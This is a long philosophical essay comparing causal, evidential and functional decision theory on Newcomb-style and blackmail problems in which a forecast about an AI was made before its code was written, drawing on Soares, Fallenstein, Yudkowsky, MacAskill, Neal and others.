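The first example is an ordinary blackmail case. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can perfectly predict its behavior from its source code has developed a computer virus. If the researcher releases the virus, both will lose at least $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was released, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, and so releases the virus. If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it can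 protect itself by becoming an agent that refuses to pay.

In the "retro blackmail" version, the researcher has the AI's *original* source code. The AI knows the situation and can modify itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to use the virus. The researcher knows this and takes it into account. The virus would cost each side $150 million, and the demand is again $100 million.

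Soares and Fallenstein think the AI should clearly commit itself to refusing. The researcher could then work out from the original code that the AI would commit itself, and would leave it alone. A CDT agent doesn't commit. It treats the researcher's model of it as a separate agent whose decisions it can't influence, so it sees nothing to gain from committing. If the model commits to refusing, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the real agent does. If the model doesn't commit, the researcher will release the virus, and an agent that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

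Every program that a CDT agent would rewrite itself into has the same weakness. Thinking about the problem before the researcher gets the code doesn't help either, since the original code is already written. The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that an agent certain that the researcher's model would avoid the protective patch would pay $49 million to stop anyone from applying it. Such an agent expects to be blackmailed and thinks the patch would leave it $50 million worse off. After also paying the blackmailer, it would have lost $149 million.

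The blackmailer in the example is a perfect predictor, but the threat would work with a much less accurate one. With these figures, a risk-neutral blackmailer profits on average if the chance of payment is above 60%, and a risk-averse one would need a higher chance. The blackmailer also doesn't have to find the AI by luck, because anyone who obtains the original code can set up a problem that began, in causal terms, before the AI could do anything about it. The exception for early predictions therefore gives people a reason to look for old code.

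A human designer writing the original code is much better placed, because the researcher will study that code and the designer's choice therefore affects whether the virus comes out. Even a designer who cares only about causal effects would write code that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the AI and expect it to correct their mistakes. An AI that starts out with CDT will protect itself against future blackmailers, but not against anyone who already has its original code.

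The designer is still not completely safe. Suppose a blackmailer studied her before she wrote any code, concluded that her AI would pay, and will act on that conclusion without ever looking at the code. By causal reasoning, writing code that refuses to pay would then only raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. Moving the decision from the AI to its designer makes the cut-off earlier, but someone with even older information can still exploit her.

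### When the AI cannot learn the date

A dated exception is useless if the AI can't find out the date. Sjölander doesn't consider this case, but his threshold extends to it easily; the calculation here is new and not his. Let q be the chance that the prediction came from the finished code, with the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Otherwise it came before the code, at even odds. As with the investor who might test the software before signing, Δ is then 0.98q, and one-boxing code pays once q exceeds about 0.1%. The table compares it with two-boxing code, and with dated code for an AI that *can* learn the date:

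| q | One-boxing code earns | Two-boxing code earns | Dated code earns, if the AI learns the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500,490 | $500,510 | $501,489 |
| 1% | $504,900 | $496,100 | $505,890 |
| 10% | $549,000 | $452,000 | $549,900 |
| 50% | $745,000 | $256,000 | $745,500 |

A designer who thinks there is at least a 1% chance that the predictor will read the finished code should have an AI without dates one-box every time. The required chance is higher if the predictor is less accurate or the two prizes are closer in size. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, the chance has to exceed 5%. If the predictor is 99% accurate but the large prize is only ten times the small one, it has to exceed about 10%.

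If the AI can learn the date, the exception returns, but it adds only $1,000 × (1 − q) compared with always one-boxing, so a designer should never spend more than $1,000 per problem on finding out dates. The dates also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one in 500 records that date a prediction before the code is wrong because the predictor had really read the code. The AI then does better to ignore the records and one-box, because if it relied on them, it would lose about $1,960 per problem on average from the errors and gain just under $1,000 from the exception. In practice, a CDT designer would often build an AI that one-boxes even when the prediction was probably made before the code was written.

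The designer makes this calculation, not the AI. An AI that still runs ordinary CDT when it faces the boxes will take both boxes, no matter how high q is, so the designer has to build in one-boxing.

A CDT agent can one-box, even at the last minute, if it can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses this case. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more. If it is the real agent, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An agent that cares about the real payout in both cases will therefore one-box if it thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that it is the simulation. Neal relies on the same idea when he recommends one-boxing against a predictor who simulates people's thoughts. But an AI that knows the predictor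 finished before its code existed can be sure that it isn't in the predictor's simulation, so it would two-box.

### Is the date arbitrary?

A CDT agent builds son-of-CDT because it disagrees with the choices it would otherwise make later. In Arbital's illustration, an agent that expects a visit from the predictor might pay $100, or even $100,000, to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the predictor had left, the same agent would pay $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Economists call this reversal *dynamic inconsistency* and usually regard it as a sign of irrationality.

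The cut-off can also depend on an accident. Suppose two CDT agents start out identical, but one gains the power to rewrite itself at seven and the other at nine, and a 99% accurate predictor scans both at eight. The agent that rewrote itself at seven will one-box and earn $990,000 on average. The agent that had to wait until nine will two-box and earn $11,000. Arbital's entry on son-of-CDT describes the moment of writing as having "magical significance" for the new agent. One participant in the seven o'clock argument remarked that every agent with a better decision theory must have developed from something without one. An adult who didn't understand the theory as a child has no special reason to mark the day she learned it. (Functional decision theorists avoid the date by asking what the prediction depends on.)

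A causal designer could answer that the date isn't arbitrary, because it marks the limit of what she could influence. Accidents often decide such limits. For example, a fire brigade can't save a house that burned down before anyone called.

That seems a fair answer for a single decision-maker, but AI development involves several. A board that has promised a one-boxing AI will disagree with the programmers it hires later about forecasts that relied on the promise. Once the AI can modify itself, it may want an even later cut-off. Each has a good causal reason for a different cut-off, and the earlier decision-makers will spend money to stop later ones from changing it.

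*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) sets out a reply causal decision theorists can make to the charge of inconsistency. An agent that commits to one-boxing before the prediction gives up $1,000 but causes the predictor to fill the box. An agent that one-boxes after the prediction only gives up the $1,000. At both times the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Only the effect of the decision has changed, so the reversal of preferences is an illusion.

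Yudkowsky's own test is based only on outcomes. If the predictor foresees early commitments and last-minute decisions equally well, one-boxers get the same amount of money whenever they decide, so an agent gains nothing by paying to decide early. He admits that a causal decision theorist would object, because she thinks an agent who commits early causes the good result, while a late one-boxer merely receives it. This disagreement is close to the original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

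By the same test, EDT is inconsistent too. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, people drink one of two sodas at random. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000, while the other gives them a desire for vanilla and earns them nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavor, 90% turn out to have drunk the soda that creates a desire for it. When choosing the ice cream, an EDT agent picks chocolate, because she expects $900,000 from it and $101,000 from vanilla. Before drinking the soda, she would have committed herself to vanilla, because she expected $501,000 from that and $500,000 from committing to chocolate. An EDT designer who finished the code before the sodas were handed out would therefore make the AI choose vanilla, even though an AI that reasoned as she does would choose chocolate.

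Yudkowsky also concedes that an agent can want a different algorithm even if her current one isn't bad. If a superintelligence threatened to kill your daughter unless you made a certain choice by alphabetical order, it would be rational to become someone who chooses alphabetically, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. He therefore counts an agent's wish for a different algorithm against her decision theory only when payoffs depend on *what* she decides, not *how* she decides it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition when the predictor doesn't care why people one-box.

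### Rachel and Irene

The best-known defence of CDT on this point is a 1999 passage by the philosopher James Joyce, which Yudkowsky and Arbital both quote at length. A psychologist puts $1,000,000 into the accounts of people she expects to turn down an extra $1,000. Irene turns down the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and isn't. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She says she knew this, and that it was reasonable to take the $1,000 because it was the most she could get.

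Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, since she would have been better off as the refusing type. But it doesn't follow that refusing is rational, because Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". She can consistently think that everyone should take the $1,000, whichever type they are, and envy people whose type got them a million dollars.

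Arbital replies on behalf of logical decision theory that Rachel treats her type as fixed while she is still settling it. Her algorithm is still computing its answer, and that answer determines her type. Yudkowsky adds that all Rachel needs to share with Irene is the decision to refuse. By contrast, a smoker in the smoking lesion problem may envy people without the lesion, but she has no reason to wish for a different way of deciding.

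Joyce's reply shows that Rachel isn't contradicting herself, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to build a Rachel or an Irene. Joyce's reasoning favours building an Irene if the psychologist is going to examine the finished product, because the designer can still secure Irene's options. It favours building a Rachel if the psychologist has already finished and won't look again. A designer who accepts Joyce's position would therefore adopt the dated exception, and nothing in that position would give them reason to see it as a compromise.

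Rachel wishes she had been Irene's type when the psychologist examined her, because she would then have been rich. An AI whose code was written after the forecast would need a different wish. If the forecaster studied only the developer, giving the AI Irene's code would not have put more money in the box, so the AI would have to wish for a different developer.

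## Does it matter how an early prediction was made?

In *Can you control the past*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is your great-grandfather, who died long ago and was right about 80% of the time. He left the two boxes in the attic for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. Carlsmith favours one-boxing in general, but he feels more drawn to two-boxing in this version. A CDT agent would take both boxes, but an EDT agent would still take only one, because she expects $800,000 from one box and $201,000 from two.

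Suppose the old man made his prediction before you were born. A functional decision theorist would want to know how he made it. If he had noticed that people in your family can't resist taking money, then the family's greed resembles the lesion. If he instead worked through the problem as a sensible heir would and wrote down his conclusion, he went through your own reasoning decades before you did. On the functional view, it doesn't matter that you did not exist yet. An FDT agent therefore has no use for the exception for early predictions that a causal designer would write into the code.

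### A dependence without a date

For Yudkowsky and Soares, a prediction *subjunctively depends* on the agent's decision function just as the two calculators' answers depend on addition. The predictor can use any accurate representation of that function, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. It doesn't have to run the agent's own program. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it.

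Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since a different display would have led to a different note. But subjunctive dependence doesn't need a causal link, or even a shared origin. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could each invent arithmetic and build calculators that always agree. Similarly, a forecaster and a developer who had never heard of each other could arrive at the same decision procedure, and the forecast would then depend subjunctively on what that procedure recommends.

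The output of a decision function, like the sum of two numbers, doesn't have a date. An FDT agent therefore can't imagine her choice today differing from a competent prediction of it, whether the prediction was made yesterday or a century ago. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the version of the theory published in a philosophy journal, relies on the same relation between choice and prediction.

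In a reply to Carlsmith, Soares says an agent can't have this kind of control over anything that happened before its earliest instantiation, meaning the first time that anything ran it. If the agent is the whole AI, it can't control an early correlation, because nothing ran the AI before design time. But Soares distinguishes a whole mind from the small procedure that settles a simple choice. He imagines a predictor called Omicron who has no idea what picture you would draw, but can easily tell whether you would one-box. The drawing would depend on your memories and mood, while the choice of boxes may depend only on a short calculation that many other people also perform, and that somebody may have performed long before you were born.

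Soares thinks his decision procedure controls what comes after each place it runs. He sees himself as a person who follows that procedure, and he doesn't think he personally controls the past. In his analogy, someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and then places a bet. If you later test whether 1,331 is prime, your longer calculation includes the same check, but it would be odd to say your calculation caused the bet.

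An investor forecasting what a company's trading software will do is often in Omicron's position. She can't foresee the wording of the software's reports, but she may be able to work out whether a profit-maximizing program would accept a certain deal. If the software later uses the same calculation to decide, she did that calculation in her spreadsheet before anyone wrote the code.

A prediction's accuracy alone doesn't create the dependence. Soares describes a choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head, where you are told that your choice will match a coin somebody has already tossed. The result of the toss doesn't depend on your choice, however well the two match. Carlsmith asked whether what matters is that a prediction is sensitive to the choice, not merely correct, and Soares agreed.

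A prediction can also be partly sensitive. Soares notes that a predictor who reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses at random will be right 97.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the great-grandfather could reach 80% accuracy by using skill 60% of the time and guessing otherwise. Let m be the chance that the prediction would have been different if the agent's procedure had given the other answer. For an FDT agent, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by m, so she one-boxes when m × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or m > 0.001. Sjölander's condition on Δ has the same form, but Δ measures a physical effect and m measures a logical one. If a tenth of the great-grandfather's skill came from working through the problem and the rest from knowing the family, m would be 0.06, and the expected value of one-boxing would still be $59,000 higher than that of two-boxing. An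 FDT agent who doesn't know how an early prediction was made should therefore one-box unless she is almost sure that nobody modelled her procedure.

### The same twins in two graphs

A causal decision theorist will object that m doesn't measure an effect. MacDermott and colleagues show where the disagreement lies by drawing two causal graphs of the same situation, in which two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents know that their code will compile into the same policy, but each can find out what that policy does only by deciding. Suppose the payoffs are those of Soares and Fallenstein, with 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

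The graphs differ in what counts as changing an agent's policy. Under *physical causation*, changing her policy means altering the result of compiling her own copy of the code. The source code is then a common cause of her policy and her twin's, and altering hers leaves her twin's unchanged, so she gains 1 by defecting whatever her twin does. Under *logical causation*, changing her policy means changing how the source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The graph then has an arrow from her policy to her twin's, and cooperating gets her 2 instead of 1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading FDT as a form of CDT that uses logical causation and chooses a decision rule instead of a single act.

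Logical causation makes no difference in the usual Newcomb problem. The predictor has examined the agent, so the agent's rule physically influenced the prediction, and a causal theorist who evaluated rules instead of acts would one-box too. But if the prediction was made before the code was written, the physical graph has no arrow from the AI's rule to the prediction, as in Sjölander's model. The logical graph can have one, provided the forecaster computed the rule. An early prediction is therefore more like the twin case than the usual Newcomb problem, and someone who rejects logical causation has no reason to one-box.

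Carlsmith thinks the twins show that CDT is wrong. In his version, they are deterministic programs with exactly the same inputs, each in a room with a whiteboard. If one is offered ten million dollars to write something its twin doesn't write, it will fail every time. An agent that reasons "even if he cooperates, I do better by defecting" is considering an outcome that can't happen. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if the program is in fact going to defect, both twins cooperating is just as impossible as one cooperating alone. Ruling out the impossible outcomes then leaves only one, so there is nothing to choose between. FDT needs a reason to consider mutual cooperation but exclude one twin cooperating alone when both are impossible, and nobody has yet supplied a general one.

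Carlsmith's example is also more favourable to FDT than most early forecasts would be, because the twins share every line of code. A forecaster working before the AI is designed has no code to copy and can at best match the small procedure.

### Categories and simulations

Neal finds two ways a Newcomb predictor could really work. One is to sort people into categories and look up how often the members of each category take one box, which requires no exotic technology. Suppose 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% of people one-box, and the rest to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group, and for a random 14% of the larger group, will be right 77% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. That is far above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

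Neal defends two-boxing against such a predictor with a simpler case. A predictor makes a single prediction for all the adults of Toronto. It fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would one-box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most would two-box. You know that 80% of them would make the same choice, but not which choice. If you consider yourself a typical Torontonian, your own choice is 80% likely to match the majority's, so one-boxing is good evidence that the boxes are full. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who two-box always leave with $1,000 more than those who don't. The correlation might come from the climate, from shared genes or from a book that sold well locally. Neal would take both boxes if he knew which of these was the cause, and he concludes that he should also take both without knowing.

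Ahmed rejected a similar argument of Pollock's. He argued that the agent's act is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns about the common cause, so she faces two different problems and may answer them differently. This blocks the inference from what she should do when she knows the cause to what she should do when she doesn't. But it doesn't make one-boxing in Toronto look any better, since each one-boxer could have had the same box and another $1,000.

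For a causal decision theorist, Neal's argument applies equally well when the prediction was made before the code was written. A forecaster can count how earlier trading programs behaved, and the argument holds even if the next program doesn't exist yet. An evidential AI may also agree. In one of Neal's examples, a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only what she studies, and that philosophy students nearly always two-box. She can deduce that her box is empty before she chooses, so her choice adds no evidence. An AI that could read its own specifications and knew the forecaster's rule would be in the same position.

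The case is less clear for FDT, because the forecaster's statistics may record the output of the agent's own decision procedure. This would happen if the earlier trading programs used the same decision module as the new one. An FDT agent would then treat the records much like a model of itself, and would one-box. People reason in different and untidy ways, so their decision procedures probably overlap little, but the overlap could be almost complete among AIs that share code.

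Neal thinks a predictor can be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. He claims that a CDT agent would then one-box, because it might itself be the simulation. This claim relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of.

An AI can apparently rule this out if it knows that the prediction came before its code, but it has to learn the date from records. A forecaster who guessed the code correctly and ran it would have given the simulated AI the same records, so it too would have read that its code was written after the forecast. The AI can therefore rely on the records only if nobody could have guessed the code. That is a safe assumption for a system whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, but much less safe for a trading rule of fifty lines. If somebody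 did guess correctly, the code first existed on the forecaster's machine, and the company was wrong to think that the forecast came first.

Many early forecasts would fall between Neal's two kinds. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI to use FDT and works out on paper what FDT recommends. She has done more than count cases, but she hasn't simulated anyone's thoughts. By Neal's reasoning, the AI should presumably take both boxes, because "agents that use FDT" is a category like any other and her notes are not a conscious being that the AI might turn out to be. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly accept notes on scratch paper as a model of the agent, so by their reasoning the AI would take only one box.

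### Could the decision have come first?

There is also an argument for one-boxing that uses only ordinary causation. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn separates a decision, a state of mind ending in an intention, from the act that carries it out. Taking one box can't influence an earlier prediction. But if the decision already existed when the predictor looked, it caused both the prediction and the act, so a causal decision theorist should decide to one-box.

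Spohn models this on the toxin puzzle, invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will refuse, and since you know this, you can't sincerely intend to drink. Spohn replies that being decided at midnight includes refusing to reconsider, and that the rational course is to decide before midnight and then drink the toxin without further thought.

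He makes the same point about smoking. He agrees that you should smoke in the usual lesion case, but says that if the desire to smoke caused cancer even without smoking, you should avoid having the desire, and so you wouldn't smoke. He thinks a decision to two-box is like that harmful desire.

Participants in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the boxes after the prediction, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. He answers that you may have been committed all along without having thought about it, just as you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal rejects this answer because people can reconsider a view they already hold and change it.

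The suggestion is more plausible for an AI with fixed code than for a person. The code settles how the AI will answer a problem before the AI meets it, and a predictor who reads the code can detect this commitment. But the commitment doesn't exist until the code is written. If the prediction was made before then, the AI's decision can't have caused it, and Spohn doesn't appeal to any other kind of causation. The situation then matches a different graph, which Spohn takes from Eells, in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. Spohn agrees that the rational choice in that case is to take both boxes. His argument could still apply to a company that settled the AI's policy before the prediction, but then the company, not the AI, would have made the early decision.

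### A forecaster who cannot tell which theory the AI will use

FDT handles predictions made before the agent existed better than Spohn's account does, because it requires only that somebody computed the right procedure. One commenter on Soares's argument found a gap in this. Suppose you are torn between CDT and logical decision theory, and Omicron knows what each theory recommends but can't predict which one you will adopt. Then you have no incentive to become an agent that one-boxes against Omicron. Soares had already acknowledged that when a person is still undecided, her choice depends on much more about her, including her personality and the last argument she heard. Her decision procedure is then nearly her whole self, which Omicron can't model.

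A designer choosing between theories is in the same position. Suppose a forecaster reads the published papers before anyone has written the code, and learns that FDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box. She guesses that the company will use FDT, so she fills the box.

| Who is asking | What they imagine changing | One-boxing or FDT | Two-boxing or CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, if it runs FDT | What FDT recommends | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
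| The designer | Which theory the AI runs | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The AI reasons that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the forecaster would have worked this out and left the box empty. The designer reasons that the forecaster has already made her guess, and that installing CDT won't change it. Their reasoning is consistent, because the money depends on what FDT recommends but not on whether this particular AI runs it. If the AI doesn't know which theory the forecaster guessed, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times the chance that she guessed FDT, so the AI one-boxes if that chance is more than one in a thousand.

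An early prediction can therefore give an FDT agent a good reason to one-box without giving anybody a reason to build an FDT agent. A designer who follows FDT herself would have to ask whether the forecaster had modelled her own decision procedure, which is a question about forecasts of developers. The same example shows a drawback of making the procedure very small. Somebody is more likely to have computed a smaller procedure long ago, but they can infer less from the result about what any given AI will do.

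### Modelling a procedure or tracking a correlate

FDT must distinguish a predictor who modelled the AI's decision procedure from one who relied on something merely correlated with it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between the two, and that most predictors would rely on correlations. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or she might have painted the transparent box green, your favourite colour, to tempt you to take it. Neither method involves anything like your algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing, even though the appeal of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to support FDT.

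A defender of FDT can agree to two-box in these cases, as the researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill, and Neal's Toronto example makes that answer look sensible. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

MacAskill's argument about the line between statistical regularity and prediction begins with a physical process, such as the lesion, that both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the box. An FDT agent treats this as a mere statistical regularity and takes both boxes. Now suppose that another agent looks at the lesion, sees that it will make you one-box, and puts the money in the box. FDT would presumably switch to one-boxing, although the lesion is still the underlying cause of both your choice and the money. Then suppose that the other agent only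 half understands what she is doing, or doesn't understand it at all. Somewhere in this series a tiny change must change FDT's recommendation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter that much.

A flip is not a serious problem by itself. An EDT agent switches when a predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and nobody objects, because the two options are worth nearly the same at that point. FDT could switch just as smoothly if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, with m falling gradually as the other agent understands less. But nobody has a way to measure m. A forecaster might rely partly on rules of thumb about software companies and partly on thinking through the AI's problem. If m is 0.06, one-boxing is worth $59,000 more to an FDT agent. If m is 0.0006, two-boxing is worth $400 more. We can't tell these cases apart from the forecaster's track record,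 and interviewing her may not help either.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite. We can often tell how to read a forecaster's symbols from what she does with them, since she fills the box after writing one thing and leaves it empty after writing another. But that doesn't settle how alike two procedures must be to count as running the same algorithm. This vagueness is most serious for early forecasts, because a model made before the AI's code existed can match it only in function, while copies of a program at least have matching code.

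Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to the next step. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent must suppose something mathematically false, that a function which in fact returns "one box" returns "two boxes". Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that the box would be empty, that it would be full, or that it would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that ordinary people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. This is some evidence that the task is possible, but it doesn't give a designer a method to program.

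Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box". That could be true or false without violating mathematics. It would probably work for FDT in the usual Newcomb problem, because the predictor examined the agent and found out what kind she was. It would not work for an early prediction, because what kind of agent an AI is depends on its code, which was written after the forecast. Unless the supposition is allowed to change the past, the forecast stays the same and the AI takes both boxes. The simpler supposition makes FDT easier to state, but it also makes the date of the prediction matter again.

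In one of MacAskill's cases, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. She left a note saying that the simulation chose right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your procedure had chosen left, the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. By this reasoning, the left box is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars.

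Soares responds to examples of this type by arguing that if the predictor reasoned correctly, you can't both see the bomb and take the left box, so you shouldn't evaluate the choice as if you could. Schwarz calls FDT's advice in a comparable blackmail case insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A later forum post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as deadlocked.

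An early forecast would rarely lead an FDT agent to take the left box with the bomb in it. The dead predictor had simulated the person now facing the boxes, which a forecaster working before design time usually can't do. If m is the chance that the forecaster's prediction tracked the AI's procedure, there is a probability of 1 − m that the bomb would be there whatever the procedure chose. If the explosion would cost the AI $10 million, it would take the left box only if that probability were below one in 100,000. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the same AI would one-box against a forecaster who had just over one chance in a thousand of having modelled it.

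## What if the forecast was about the developer?

Before an AI's code exists, a forecaster can still study the people who will write it. Suppose the forecaster looks at a developer's earlier projects and published opinions, predicts whether her next AI will one-box, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The developer then writes the code and keeps whatever the AI wins. Her dispositions led to both the forecast and the code, so she is like the participant in Newcomb's problem, except that she chooses what code to write instead of how many boxes to take. She is also like the smoker, with her dispositions in place of the lesion.

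A developer who follows CDT treats the forecast as already fixed and writes two-boxing code. One who follows EDT writes one-boxing code if doing so would raise her probability that the box is full by more than a tenth of a percentage point, given the usual prizes. For one who follows FDT, the choice depends on how the forecaster reached the prediction. She writes one-boxing code if the forecaster worked through her reasoning, because the forecaster then computed her decision about the code, and two-boxing code if the forecaster went by her age or her employer.

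In the earlier example, a designer could gain $1,000 by installing CDT after a forecaster had guessed FDT and filled the box. This changes if the forecaster made the guess by thinking through the designer's own choice between the two theories. A designer who follows FDT then can't treat the guess as fixed. She would expect an empty box if she installed CDT, so she writes one-boxing code.

### Two firms with different habits

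Suppose two equally large firms build all the AIs in question. Developers at the first firm write one-boxing code 90% of the time, and developers at the second 10% of the time. The forecaster knows this and predicts by firm, filling the box for every project at the first firm and leaving it empty for every project at the second. With 100 projects at each firm, the results are:

| | First firm (box full) | Second firm (box empty) | Average over both firms |
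|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing code | 90 projects, $1,000,000 each | 10 projects, $0 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing code | 10 projects, $1,001,000 each | 90 projects, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

The averages match those Huttegger calculates for an ordinary Newcomb problem with a 90% reliable predictor. Within each firm, however, two-boxing code earns $1,000 more, a kind of reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. One-boxing code has the higher overall average only because most of it comes from the firm whose boxes are full.

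A developer who knows that the forecaster bases forecasts on the developer's firm, and who knows her own firm's reputation, is like Neal's philosophy student, who could work out what was in her box before choosing. Under EDT, a developer at the first firm now compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing code with $1,001,000 for two-boxing code, and a developer at the second compares $0 with $1,000. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing code at both firms.

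If every developer knew all this and acted on it, nobody would write one-boxing code and the first firm would soon lose its reputation. The example therefore needs developers who don't know the method, or who reason differently from the developer now deciding.

### How much does the developer have to know?

She has to know a great deal. Suppose she knows that the forecaster bases the forecast on a participant's firm, but doesn't know whether hers is the one-boxing firm. If she considers herself a typical employee, her own decision is evidence about what her colleagues usually do, and therefore about the forecast. The expected payoffs go back to exactly $900,000 and $101,000. Neal proves more generally that if a participant knows nothing that distinguishes one category from another, knowing which one she is in doesn't help her.

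A fairly confident opinion about her colleagues wouldn't be enough either. By Bayes' rule, EDT recommends two-boxing code only if the chance that she has mixed up the two firms is below about one in 8,900.

She might instead be sure of her firm's reputation but unsure whether the forecaster judged her by her firm or studied her individually, with the same 90% accuracy. If the forecaster studied her individually, her choice shifts the probability of a full box by 80 percentage points. A one in 800 chance of this makes the overall shift a tenth of a point, and EDT recommends one-boxing code if the chance is any higher.

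| What the developer knows | One-boxing code is worth | Two-boxing code is worth | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | $900,000 | $101,000 | One-boxing code |
| The method, and that hers is the first firm | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing code |
| The method, but not which firm is which | $900,000 | $101,000 | One-boxing code |
| That hers is the first firm, with a 5% chance that the forecaster studied her individually | $995,000 | $956,000 | One-boxing code |

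Some methods rely on traits that people can't observe in themselves, such as brain volume and gene variants, which Neal mentions. A forecaster might use a statistical model that groups developers by faint patterns in their old code. A developer could know how large each group is, how often its members write one-boxing code and what the forecaster predicts for each group. But because she doesn't know which group she belongs to, she could still learn something about the forecast from her own choice.

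EDT can still recommend one box to a developer who doubts that a forecast based on her colleagues applies to her, perhaps because she has thought of an argument that none of them know. In one of Neal's scenarios, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and a participant knows that she belongs to a 20% minority that the predictor can't identify. After choosing, she should still think the prediction about her is 56% likely to be right, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one box.

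EDT also gives the developer a motive to remain ignorant. Suppose she doesn't know which firm is which but could look it up. If she doesn't look, she writes one-boxing code and expects $900,000. If she looks, she will write two-boxing code whatever she finds, so she expects $501,000, provided that looking isn't evidence about the forecast. She would therefore pay up to $399,000 to avoid finding out.

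Neal makes a related complaint about a lesion that affects people's decision rule. He thinks EDT would recommend paying for a test for the lesion and then smoking whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. But EDT seems to recommend paying to avoid the test. With the payoffs used earlier, and half the population having the lesion, an untested EDT agent refrains and expects $990,000, while a tested one smokes and expects $501,000. Paying to avoid the test is hardly more sensible, so Neal's complaint still holds. A CDT agent would pay neither to take the test nor to avoid it, since she smokes regardless.

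### Can the developer learn enough by thinking?

The tickle defence offers another source of knowledge, since it requires the developer to know her own beliefs and desires but nothing about firms or methods. Huttegger complains that its defenders, such as Eells and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, never properly explained how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires. He models deliberation as a gradual process that produces this knowledge.

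He starts from a model by Skyrms. The developer begins with some probability that she will write two-boxing code. This probability rises while two-boxing code has the higher expected value and falls while it has the lower one. Her choice is also evidence about whether the box is full, and the strength of that evidence is the gap between the chance of a full box given one-boxing code and the chance given two-boxing code. With the two firms, the gap starts at 0.8. Skyrms assumes that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

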